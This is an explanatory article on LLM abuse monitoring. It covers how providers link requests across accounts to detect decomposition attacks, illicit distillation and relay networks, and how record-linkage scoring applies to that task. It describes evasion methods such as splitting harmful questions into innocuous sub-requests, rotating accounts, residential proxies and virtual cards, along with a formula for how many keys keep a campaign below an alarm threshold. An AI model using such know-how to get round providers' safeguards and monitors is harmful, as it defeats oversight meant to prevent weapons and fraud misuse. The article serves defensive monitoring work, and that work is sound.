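# Linking requests across accounts in LLM abuse monitoring: account, timing, routing and content signals, and their limits

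## Why abuse monitoring has to group requests

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run large language models on their own servers. Customers send text to these models through a chat window or an API, an interface that their software calls directly. The companies forbid some uses, such as getting help with weapons or fraud, or copying a model's abilities wholesale. Abuse monitoring is how they find customers who break these rules. The simplest form uses a classifier, a second model that scores how harmful a single request or answer looks.

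Checking requests one at a time works when a single request reveals the abuse. In several of the largest cases that providers have reported, no single request did, because the people responsible spread the work over many ordinary-looking requests, and often over many accounts.

### What a provider records and what it wants to know

A request is one message to the model and its answer. A session is all the requests in one continuous conversation or one run of an automated agent. Each session belongs to an account, the identity under which the provider bills and logs requests. Software identifies its account with an API key, a credential that works much like a password, and one account may have several keys. An account may also belong to an organisation, such as a company with one contract and a dozen teams. The provider knows these groupings because it set them up.

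Abuse investigations concern two other groupings, operators and campaigns, which no log contains. The operator is the person or organisation that controls a set of requests, whatever accounts carry them. A campaign is all the requests that one operator sends toward one goal. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a provider with minimal records. For each request, the log holds the key, the time of arrival, the time the model finished and the time the last byte left the server. It does not record which programs sent the requests, so the provider "sees keys, never workers". Khilar deliberately leaves out the payment, network and device records that real providers usually have as well, but even with those records a provider has to infer the operator.

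Finding that requests share an operator does not establish abuse. The traffic Khilar tested included a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own keys. The timing test correctly linked the keys, but it classified the company's traffic the same way as that of a campaign that shuffles its requests among keys.

### Three forms of distributed abuse

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who wants to defraud the elderly. A well-guarded model refuses the direct question, but it will suggest ways to express empathy or describe common scams against older people, and the attacker then combines the answers. They automated the attack with a second model, controlled by the attacker, that writes the sub-questions, extracts what is useful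 from the guarded model's answers, and combines it. They criticize existing safeguards for judging whether a single answer is permissible, when the danger lies in what an attacker can infer from all the answers together.

People use this method outside the laboratory. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic threat report, a weapons group in Yemen split its programming work across many conversations so that no single prompt would expose the plan.

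Distillation is the training of one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means collecting a model's answers at scale, without permission, to train another model. Each prompt can look like an ordinary business request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that tells the model it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. It attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three such campaigns.

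A relay is a service that forwards its own users' requests to a provider through accounts it controls. For example, a homework app might send each pupil's question to a model through one of fifty accounts and present the answer as its own. The questions are genuine, so the accounts look to the provider like fifty separate customers interested in school subjects.

Relays and bulk distillation can both produce training data, but they leave very different traces. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegations of both. Anthropic alleges that operators it linked to Alibaba ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through Claude and used the answers as training data. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query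 Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, calculates that the bulk campaign sent several hundred exchanges per account per day, while one relay, with almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, sent about six. A volume limit might catch the bulk campaign, but a limit low enough to catch the relay would also flag the many ordinary users who send more than six requests a day.

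Relays show that an account can be too large a unit for grouping requests as well as too small. Anthropic describes a proxy network that resold access, had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping that traffic by account will combine a distiller's requests with those of customers who had no part in the distillation.

### How evidence grows with the number of linked requests

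Suppose a monitor gives every request a score, scaled so that ordinary requests average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that a campaign's requests average slightly more, by an amount e. If e is 0.1, one request tells the provider almost nothing. Now add up the scores of v requests from the same campaign. The expected total is v times e. The chance variation in that total grows only with the square root of v, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the evidence, in standard deviations above ordinary traffic:

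evidence ≈ e × √v

Khilar uses this relation for a monitor that accumulates evidence on each key. With e = 0.1 it gives the following.

| Requests examined together | Evidence (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A campaign's 10,000 requests, all linked | 10 |
| The 100 requests on one of the campaign's 100 unlinked accounts | 1 |
| The same 10,000 requests, mixed into 1,000,000 from all customers | 1 |
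| A task of 20 requests, all linked | 0.45 |

A score ten standard deviations above average rules out chance for practical purposes, but about 16% of innocent accounts score at least one standard deviation above average by luck. Among 10,000 accounts, the campaign's 100 would be hard to pick out from the nearly 1,600 innocent ones that score at least that high. Pooling all the traffic doesn't help either, because the noise from a million requests again hides the signal, so the provider needs to pool roughly the right group of requests.

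Khilar rearranges the relation to show that an operator needs about n × e² / z² keys to keep n requests below an alarm set at z standard deviations. For 10,000 requests and an alarm at 3 standard deviations, that is 12 keys, far fewer than 100 accounts.

The arithmetic assumes that the scores are independent and that innocent customers average 0, but real customers often have a different average. A toxicology laboratory's requests, for example, tend to score above 0 every day, so its total grows in the same way as an abuse campaign's. Linking more requests can therefore establish whether a group differs from average traffic, but not whether the difference is due to abuse.

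The last row of the table matters most for decomposition attacks, which tend to be short. In a public dataset that Chen and colleagues built in 2025, each harmful task is split into three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. To reach 3 standard deviations with 20 requests, e would have to be about 0.67, and requests with a signal that strong would hardly count as innocuous. Adding up faint scores therefore seems hopeless for these attacks, even with perfect linkage. Grouping can help only if a monitor can read the requests side by side and recognise a plan that no separate score reflects.

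### What monitors gain from history

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this with a procedure called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A stateful defence keeps a record of a user's earlier requests. The test needed questions that guarded models refuse and weak unguarded models get wrong, but that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. If a question lacked any of these properties, either the attacker would gain nothing from the guarded model or the defender would have nothing to detect.

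GPT-4.1 produced the candidates by rewriting multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing set on hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. A question stayed in the set only if three strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models failed it in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions, and the same pipeline produced 15 on cybersecurity. The answers marked correct are the ones the strong models agreed on, so a few may be wrong.

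In these experiments, the attacker used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write sub-questions and assemble the final answer, with up to twelve calls to the guarded model in between. On the biology questions, asking GPT-5 directly produced the right answer only 1.3% of the time, because it refused nearly everything. The best jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick the model into compliance, reached 18.7%. Decomposing the questions into sub-questions reached 45.3%, and training the small model on harmless examples of splitting questions up raised this to 50.6%.

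The jump from 1.3% overstates what the attacker gained. The small model alone scores close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the guarded model added roughly 25 points. The gain also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. When Brown and colleagues gave the attacker Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model that answered 73% of the questions unaided, GPT-5 added nothing, though Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points.

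The defender had to tell whether a sub-question came from a refused question or from an ordinary WMDP question, which the same models answer freely. This is hard because both kinds of sub-question concern the same technical subjects. Each detector was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts. Training it on a fifth of the data raised that to 0.76.

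The version with user history keeps up to 30 of each user's prompts that scored as most harmful, and a model judges them together. An attacker could evade a simpler record of the most recent prompts by sending enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out. Adding history raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B. History seems to help mainly when the judge can reason about how the requests fit together.

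Even with history-based detection, a provider would still have to sort through many false alarms. When one prompt in a hundred was harmful and the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of harmful cases, 13% of history-based alarms were correct, compared with 1.5% of alarms on single prompts.

All of this depends on the provider being able to trace a user's requests to a stable identifier such as an account, an assumption Brown and colleagues state openly. They concede that an attacker could rotate accounts, but reply that new accounts take money and effort, that identity checks could increase both, and that rotation may leave its own traces. They did not test an attacker who rotates. If each account carried only two or three sub-questions, the monitor would have only that many prompts to work with, and its performance would presumably fall back toward the single-prompt level.

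Requests within one session are already grouped. For this case, Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which judge the whole conversation so far at each new message rather than only the latest message. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) re-ran prompts from that work on synthetic agent conversations built from the same data. With a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, two of the prompts caught 94% and 95% of the decomposition attacks.

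The cleanest measure of what context adds is a comparison between two of Pramod and colleagues' own monitors. Both rate the assistant's current action, but one uses only the current message and the other uses the whole conversation. Context raised the share of attacks caught from 78% to 94%, and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95. However, a single model wrote all the conversations, and a 10% false-alarm rate would mean 100,000 alarms for every million harmless conversations, which few providers could review.

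Examining requests jointly helps even more when the work is spread across accounts. Khilar placed simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic, with each account sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, while a monitor that compared accounts detected a campaign of mathematics problems in 93% of weeks. That monitor used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to find groups of accounts whose requests were unusual when taken together.

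That result probably overstates how well the method works. The simulated campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts examined, a far larger share than a real campaign would make up among a large provider's customers. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught much while keeping false alarms under control.

### False merges and false splits

Grouping can go wrong in two ways. A false merge treats unrelated users as one operator, and the provider may then ban a whole class of students for doing the same assignment. A false split treats one operator's accounts as unrelated users, so the campaign continues because no single account shows enough evidence to be noticed.

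Under the assumptions above, both errors weaken the evidence equally. Suppose a group captures a share r of a campaign's n requests, and a share p of the group's requests belong to the campaign. The evidence is then e × √(n × r × p). Evidence of 10 standard deviations falls to about 7 if the group misses half of the campaign, or if it captures the whole campaign plus an equal number of unrelated requests.

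Khilar's content monitor erred heavily toward false splits. Of the accounts it flagged, 94–100% belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. By the formula, a group that incomplete provides between a third and a little over half of the evidence that the complete campaign would. Such a group is a good starting point for an investigation, but using it to estimate the campaign's size would give a number far too low.

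When a provider tries to miss fewer of an operator's accounts, it tends to join more accounts of unrelated users, and vice versa, because operators and unrelated users produce overlapping evidence. Two accounts that pay with the same card may belong to one operator or to a married couple, and two that work through the same problems on the same evening may belong to a distiller or to two students with a deadline. If the provider requires a lot of evidence before it joins two accounts, it keeps the couple and the students separate but misses those of the operator's accounts that share little. If it requires less, it links those accounts but also joins some couples and students.

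The threshold for linking accounts should depend on how the provider will use the result. Unrelated accounts can be acceptable in a list for human review when they would be unacceptable in a list of accounts to ban. To reduce both errors at once, the provider needs another kind of record, one that shows similarities among the operator's accounts but not among the couple's or the students'.

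## Collecting the signals: accounts, payments, networks, timing and routing

A linkage signal is any recorded fact that raises or lowers the probability that the same operator is behind two accounts or requests. Its value depends on how often two accounts of the same operator match on it, and how often two unrelated accounts do. A shared country is nearly useless because millions of unrelated customers share it. A shared bank card is much better evidence, but a careful operator may use a different card for each account. The table lists the main types of signals and the usual causes of false links and missed links for each.

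| Signal | What the provider can log | Why a match suggests one operator | Causes of false merges | Causes of false splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Creation time, email, phone number, earlier bans | Scripts create accounts in batches; banned operators return | Classes or new staff signing up together | Disposable emails, bought or stolen accounts |
| Payment | Card code, card issuer, billing name, credits | Somebody has to pay for all the accounts | Company and family cards | Virtual cards, stolen cards, free credits |
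| Network address | Internet address of each request | The accounts run on one machine or in one building | Offices, campuses, mobile networks | Proxies that use home connections |
| Network owner | Company that holds the address | An operator often rents servers from few hosts | Popular cloud hosts | Servers spread over many hosts |
| Device and client | Browser traits, software version, connection style | One program or machine runs all the accounts | Widely used software | Software that changes or imitates these traits |
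| Timing | When requests arrive and finish | One program or team sets the pace | Office hours, deadlines, jobs set to run on the hour | Random delays, separate queues |
| Route | Direct API, cloud, gateway or reseller | An operator often buys access in one place | Honest customers of the same gateway | Several routes used at once |
| End-user identifier | A code that the customer attaches to a request | One code should mean one person | One code for all of an app's users | A new code for every request |

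### Accounts and payments

An account's record begins at sign-up, with the time, an email address and often a phone number. People who need thousands of accounts usually create them with scripts, which can leave a burst of sign-ups within minutes or a series of addresses built on one pattern. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), an article on research by the identity company Okta, describes people who abuse free trials of AI services to create synthetic identities in bulk. They use disposable email domains, which provide working inboxes to anyone. A match on one of these domains is strong evidence of a link between accounts if almost no ordinary customers use it, but weak evidence if it is popular with people who want to avoid marketing email. University domains can also mislead, since several hundred students may sign up in the first week of term.

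Bans can help a provider link accounts because they force an operator to move to other ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two main pools of fraudulent accounts behind the Alibaba campaign. When Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second. Accounts that become active just after a ban and continue the same work may therefore belong to the same operator. However, the accounts in the first pool had little else in common, because they used disposable emails, virtual cards and residential proxies (explained below). Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that attributed all of this traffic to Alibaba would have mistaken three companies for one.

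An account's history can also belong to someone other than the person using it. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from a victim's software vendors and used one for about three weeks against other organisations. The creation date, payment card and earlier requests tied to a stolen key belong to its owner, so any link based on them leads to the owner.

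Payment records are useful for linking accounts because a card is harder to obtain than an email address. A provider can compare cards without storing their numbers, since a payment processor can supply a stable code for each one. Virtual cards weaken this signal because an issuer can create many card numbers on demand that draw on one balance, so an operator can give every account its own. The leading digits of a card still identify the issuer, and fifty new accounts with cards from the same obscure issuer are worth reviewing. But companies also use virtual cards to give each team a separate budget, and a shared issuer is much weaker evidence than a shared card.

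Some operators leave almost no payment trail. Poison Claude, the service that Okta examined, sells access to Anthropic's models at 5–15% of the official price. According to its advertising, it does this by collecting accounts with free credits, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon Web Services, and sending each customer's request through one of them. Its customers pay in cryptocurrency. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists other ways resellers fund their discounts, including stolen cards and chargebacks, in which the buyer has the bank reverse the payment. Accounts paid for with stolen cards may each carry a different real person's name.

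### Networks, devices and clocks

Every request arrives from an internet address. Two accounts that share an address may run on the same computer, but they may also belong to colleagues in one office, and mobile networks routinely put many subscribers behind a single address. Residential proxy services make related accounts look unrelated by forwarding their traffic through ordinary home connections, so fifty accounts on one server appear to come from fifty households.

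Proxies also make location an unreliable signal. Most of the accounts in the relay that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, a Chinese company, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Qian (2026) points out in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use presumably reflects local demand, so a Singapore address doesn't show whether a customer is local or renting a connection there from elsewhere.

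Some operators hide their addresses poorly. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators used many throwaway organisations, so a search by organisation would fail, but their API traffic passed through a proxy in the United States whose address Anthropic has published. If other customers do not use such a proxy, its address can link accounts that share no sign-up details.

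IP addresses are easy to replace, but the company that holds a block of addresses and an operator's habits change less often. An example from outside language models is LapDogs, a network of hacked routers and rented servers that Chinese state hackers use to hide the origin of attacks. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) recounts how Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu of Dakota State University found the network again after four of its known servers went quiet. They searched an archive of exposed web folders for a file name from one of the old servers and found one exact match. That server led them to two more, which led them to another three. The old and new servers also ran web services on the same unusual ports. Wong and Welu concluded that blocking addresses is not enough, because "adversaries treat IP addresses as ephemeral".

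A model provider usually cannot see inside an operator's servers, so it has to look for similarities in the traffic it receives. These can include browser and device traits in a web chat, or the name and version of the client library and the way the program opens an encrypted connection in API traffic. JA4 is a standard method for condensing the encryption options that a client offers into a short fingerprint, which often stays the same when the client's IP address changes. Rescana's *LLMjacking*, a security company's advice on stolen model access, recommends monitoring JA4 fingerprints together with the numbers that identify network owners.

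Its weakness is that it identifies software, which unrelated people may share. Willison notes that the resellers mostly use two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which are also legitimate products for spreading requests over a set of credentials. A match between two accounts could mean one reseller, two competing resellers, or a reseller and a company balancing its own load. An unusual version or a rare combination of settings would be better evidence than the program's name.

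The provider already records request times for billing and for running its servers. These times can show that accounts start and stop together or that one is idle whenever another is busy, and statistical tests can sometimes detect a single program distributing jobs over several keys. Time of day alone is weak evidence, because whole countries share office hours and thousands of unrelated customers schedule automated jobs for midnight.

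Anthropic reports that it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in proxy networks, but it gives no error rates for individual signals. The causes of error listed in the table are well understood, but published figures on how often each one causes a provider to make a mistake are hard to find.

### When a request arrives through someone else

These signals are most useful when a customer deals with the provider directly, because the provider then holds the sign-up record, receives the payment and sees the IP address the customer's software connects from. When the customer goes through an intermediary, some or all of this information describes the intermediary instead.

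A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex sells access to models that other companies developed. Customers sign up with the platform and pay it, so the model's developer may learn little about them, depending on what the platform agrees to share, even though the developer may understand the abuse better. Poison Claude, for example, used AWS credits, so the sign-up times, email addresses and history of bonus credits that might link its accounts are in Amazon's records.

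A gateway is software or a service that passes an application's requests to one or more models and handles billing, logging and the choice of model. It typically sends all of its users' requests through one account with the provider. If one of 10,000 users asks for help with a weapon, the provider sees an account whose requests are almost all harmless, and banning that account would also cut off the other 9,999 users.

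Resellers and relays create the same difficulty deliberately, often by combining several routes. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes commercial services that spread traffic across different accounts and cloud platforms. This mix of accounts and platforms makes malicious use hard to detect, and no single company has the whole record.

Correctly identifying a reseller may not show who benefits. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. It also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from users of intermediaries. In the second case, the company that trained on the answers did not have to send the requests itself, so a provider could link every account that sent them and still find only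 the intermediary.

### Identifiers for end users

Some APIs let developers attach a code for the person behind each request, so the provider can tell an application's users apart. Developers usually produce this code with a hash function, which turns a text into a random-looking string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, so the provider can recognise a returning user without learning their name.

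OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* explains that the current field, `safety_identifier`, replaces an older one called `user`. The older field also helped OpenAI route similar requests to servers that had already processed part of the text. A separate field now does that, according to *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to hash a username or email address, or to send a session code for visitors who have not logged in. Session codes will cause some false splits, because a visitor who returns in a new session may look like a new person.

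OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the field as recommended but not required. OpenAI does not carry the identifier over between APIs or real-time sessions, so the developer has to send it separately in each one. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI can block one identifier from its models without blocking the organisation's other users. A false merge is serious because if a developer gives two people the same identifier, both lose access for what one of them did, and OpenAI currently has no way to unblock it. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally produce a new identifier.

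Anthropic's equivalent is `metadata.user_id`. Anthropic asks for a random identifier, a hash or another opaque code, and says it may use the code to help detect abuse. Developers should not put a name, email address or phone number in it. Anthropic's user profiles, a trial feature, can also hold the developer's own code for the user, the user's country, whether the user is a business, the user's account status, and hashes of the email address and name.

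What an app hashes affects what the provider can link. If a recipe app and a tax app apply the same plain hash function to their internal user numbers, user 12345 in each app will get the same code, although they are different people. The provider should therefore compare such codes only within one developer's account. If both apps instead hash email addresses in the same way, a match across apps is good evidence of one person. Hashed addresses are less private than they look, however, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and compare the results.

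Gateways can pass these codes along. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, from Vercel's gateway documentation, describes sending a single code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in whichever field the company uses. Vercel also sends the code with requests to OpenAI models on Azure and Bedrock, and to Anthropic models on Vertex and Bedrock. The cloud platform therefore receives the code, but whether the model's developer can use it for its own investigations depends on the platform. If one provider fails and Vercel switches to another, the second receives the same code.

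For one of its interfaces, Vercel cuts identifiers off after 64 characters, so the provider would treat two users as one if their identifiers differ only after that point. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal fits exactly, but it would not fit with a long company name in front of it.

OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, combines the code a developer supplies for each user with other information to create a hashed identity for providers that require one. If the developer leaves out this optional code, all of that developer's requests share one account-level identity, which hides the individual users.

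End-user identifiers mostly reduce false merges among the customers of honest developers. They do much less to reduce false splits, because a relay controls the field and can leave it empty, give all its customers one code, or invent a new code for every request. The provider can check the value only by comparing it with other signals.

### What gateways log and what zero retention removes

Intermediaries often keep the records that the provider lacks. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms, using 59 official documents and source-code files consulted on October 1, 2026. At least six of the eleven could record the model, time and caller for every request even when their owners had switched off content logging. The caller could be recorded as a key, a member of an organisation, a user code or a cloud login.

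| System | Record of model, time and caller without content |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter, LiteLLM | Yes, by default |
| AWS | Yes; its audit log, CloudTrail, covers the two main Bedrock calls by default |
| Cloudflare, Helicone | Yes, but the default record leaves out the caller |
| Kong | Yes, after the customer sets it up |
| Portkey | Unclear; the documentation does not state whether the model's name remains |
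| Microsoft Azure | Confirmed only for a separate gateway product, so not among the six |

The AWS record includes the model the customer requested but not a count of tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. Most of the others can include the model that actually answered, and many of the surveyed systems log token counts.

These records could help an investigation. For example, if a thief uses a company's key, the company might use the caller and time of each request to separate the thief's requests from its own. But the gateway or its customer usually holds the records, so the model's provider has to ask for them. Chen's concern is privacy, since the choice of model can reveal something about a request's topic even when nobody has stored the text.

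Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts and answers once it has processed them. This limits linkage mainly by preventing investigators from looking back. A classifier can still score a request while the model is answering it, but if an investigator discovers a suspicious account in June, there is no text from May to compare with that of other accounts. The history-based monitor that Brown and colleagues tested relies on stored prompts, so it could not work in that form without an exception to the arrangement. The loss of content matters most for operators who have already varied their cards, emails and addresses, because the other signals are weakest for them.

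Zero retention can leave account, payment, time and token records in place, because the provider still has to bill the customer. For the controls in Chen's survey, vendors promise in their documentation to remove content but make no such promise about metadata. Metadata also often lasts longer. Helicone's self-hosted version deletes the text of requests and answers after three months but sets no such limit on the rest of the record. By default, LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs, and CloudTrail keeps 90 days of history. Chen's survey covers gateways and cloud platforms, and a model developer's contract may set different rules or exceptions.

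### How many relays serve users in China

In September 2026, the security company Team Cymru published a measurement of relays that give users access to American models in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services. The relays, which users call transfer stations, issue their own keys to customers.

Press reports gave very different totals for the network's size, though both came from Team Cymru. Cimpanu (2026), in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, reported 10,000 servers, while Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, led with 80,000. Team Cymru's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their count later grew to more than 80,000. The smaller number is the better basis for calculations because it has a stated time window and a breakdown of software and hosting. The larger one gives a better idea of the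 scale, but it does not show how many relays were running at once. Neither is a count of operators, since one operator can run many servers.

More than 99% of the 10,867 relays ran one of two programs from the same developer, either sub2api (9,456 relays) or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service (1,353). The developer publishes both on GitHub, where people have copied the sub2api project more than 8,000 times. Recognising sub2api's outgoing requests would therefore be a good way for a provider to find relays, but it would do little to distinguish their operators.

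Hosting was more varied, with relays on 457 networks and no hosting company having more than about 11% of them. Blocking the largest host would miss nearly nine in ten relays and would probably affect many unrelated customers. Relay operators can also easily buy the means to avoid other signals. Of the project's 26 commercial sponsors, seven sell residential proxies and two sell accounts for AI services.

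Team Cymru also examined traffic to 304 relays in one cluster at a few American hosting companies. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but that the researchers could not confirm distillation because they could not read the prompts. Ordinary programming work could look similar, since a coding agent often sends long files and the whole conversation again with each step and receives only a short answer.

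Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. An account that connects from one of these addresses is very likely to carry other people's requests. The list will miss relays that forward their traffic through residential proxies, because the provider then sees the proxy's address instead of the one customers connect to.

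## Combining weak signals into a score, and scores into groups

Two accounts may share a network, pay with different cards and send somewhat similar prompts. To decide whether one operator controls both, a provider has to combine these matches and mismatches into a single score. Statistics offices have long faced a similar problem when they need to work out which records in two files describe the same person, despite misspelt names, old addresses and no common identification number.

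### Weighing the evidence for a pair

Fellegi and Sunter set out the standard solution in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, it uses m, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is usually below 1. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) applies the framework to finding duplicates within a single file, which is closer to a provider's task, where a match means the same operator rather than the same person.

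The following values and the calculations based on them are invented for illustration. An account's exit network is the network from which its requests reach the provider.

| Signal | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit network | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Similar prompts | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Payment instrument | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 30,000 | 0.70 |

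A shared card is strong evidence that two accounts are linked, because only one unrelated pair in 100,000 shares a card. Different cards reduce the odds of a link by only 30%, because most pairs of accounts in this operator's pool also have different cards.

Fellegi and Sunter take logarithms of these factors so that they can be added instead of multiplied. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage software, Splink, uses base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds. Agreement on all three signals then adds 8.6 + 4.3 + 14.9 = 27.8 points.

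An average factor for "same network" hides large differences between networks. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give more weight to agreement on a rare surname than on a common one. Ignoring errors, the factor for agreeing on a value is roughly one divided by the share of records that have it. So two accounts on a host used by 10% of customers get a factor of about 10, and two on a host used by 0.01% get about 10,000.

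Their treatment of missing fields suits account data less well. They give a missing name no weight for or against a match, which makes sense if a clerk forgot to record it. But an account without a card may be running on free credits, which some resellers collect deliberately, so a provider would do better to treat "no card" as a value with its own m and u.

Prompt similarity is a matter of degree, so a provider can average the embeddings of each account's requests, measure how close the two averages are, and divide the results into bands. Each band gets its own m and u, and only the highest might warrant a factor of 20. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), a review of linkage methods, also lists extensions that handle continuous values directly. In either case, the provider has to estimate u from real customers, because classes and company scripts also produce similar prompts. Khilar found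 that the strength of such benign coordination roughly doubled between two periods of one chat log, so an estimate of u may become wrong over time.

Apart from such drift, u is fairly easy to estimate. Almost any two accounts are unrelated, so the provider can sample random pairs and count how often they agree. Estimating m requires pairs known to share an operator, and confirmed campaigns are a biased source because those run by careless operators are easier to confirm. The usual alternative, expectation-maximization, needs no confirmed pairs. It starts from guesses for m and u, calculates each pair's probability of being a match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. However, it finds whichever two kinds of pair best explain the data, and these could easily be colleagues and strangers rather than pairs that do and don't share an operator.

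An operator can also lower m deliberately, for example by buying more cards. This is rare in population records, where m mostly reflects data quality because few people misreport their birthdays on purpose. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from one linkage to be used in another only if the process that generates the records has not changed, and a campaign that has just lost half its accounts is likely to change that process.

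### Why two good matches are not enough

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts. One operator controls 50 of them, and everyone else controls one each. The accounts form about 5 billion pairs, of which 1,225 belong to that operator, so the odds that a random pair shares an operator are about 1 to 4 million. The table shows how many pairs remain as the provider requires more agreement between accounts.

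| Pairs that share | Same operator | Unrelated | Odds of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1,225 | 5 billion | 1 to 4 million |
| An exit network | 980 | 10 million | 1 to 10,000 |
| An exit network and similar prompts | 588 | 300,000 | 0.002 to 1 |
| All of these and a payment instrument | 176 | 3 | 59 to 1 |

Two accounts that share a network and send similar prompts are 8,000 times more likely to have a common operator, but about 500 unrelated pairs match on both signals for every pair with a common operator. Also requiring a shared payment instrument leaves almost no unrelated pairs, but it keeps only 176 of the 1,225 pairs with a common operator.

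Fellegi and Sunter link pairs that score above an upper threshold, reject pairs that score below a lower one, and leave the "possible links" in between for a person to review. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, ranking pairs by m/u and cutting the ranking at two points leaves the fewest pairs for review. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) identifies this method as a likelihood ratio test, the standard way to choose between two hypotheses.

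The theorem doesn't use the prior odds, because it controls the error rates among unrelated pairs and among matched pairs separately. This can badly mislead a provider, since even a false-link rate of one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false links among 5 billion pairs, against at most 1,225 true ones. Setting the thresholds on the final odds is safer. Splink does this by starting the sum from the prior, which here is about −22 points. The 27.8 points from three agreements bring the total to just under 6, which corresponds to the odds of 59 to 1 in the table.

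Suppose the provider links pairs at odds of 20 to 1 or better, dismisses those at 1 to 20 or worse, and reviews those in between. A pair with the same card and network but dissimilar prompts has odds of about 1.2 to 1, so it goes to review. About 215 pairs would fit that description, few enough for a small team to review, and a little over half of them would be real links.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that two files of 100,000 records would need 10 billion comparisons, more than the largest computers of the time could economically make. Their remedy was blocking, which divides the records into blocks, for example by the sound of the surname, and compares only records within the same block. A provider could likewise compare only accounts that share a card, a device fingerprint or an exit network. Pairs that share none of these are treated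 as unrelated unexamined, so blocking reduces false links but increases missed ones. The attribute used for blocking also can't be counted again as evidence. If the provider selected pairs because they share an exit network, their odds already start at 1 to 10,000, and multiplying by 400 again would count the shared network twice.

### Signals with a common cause

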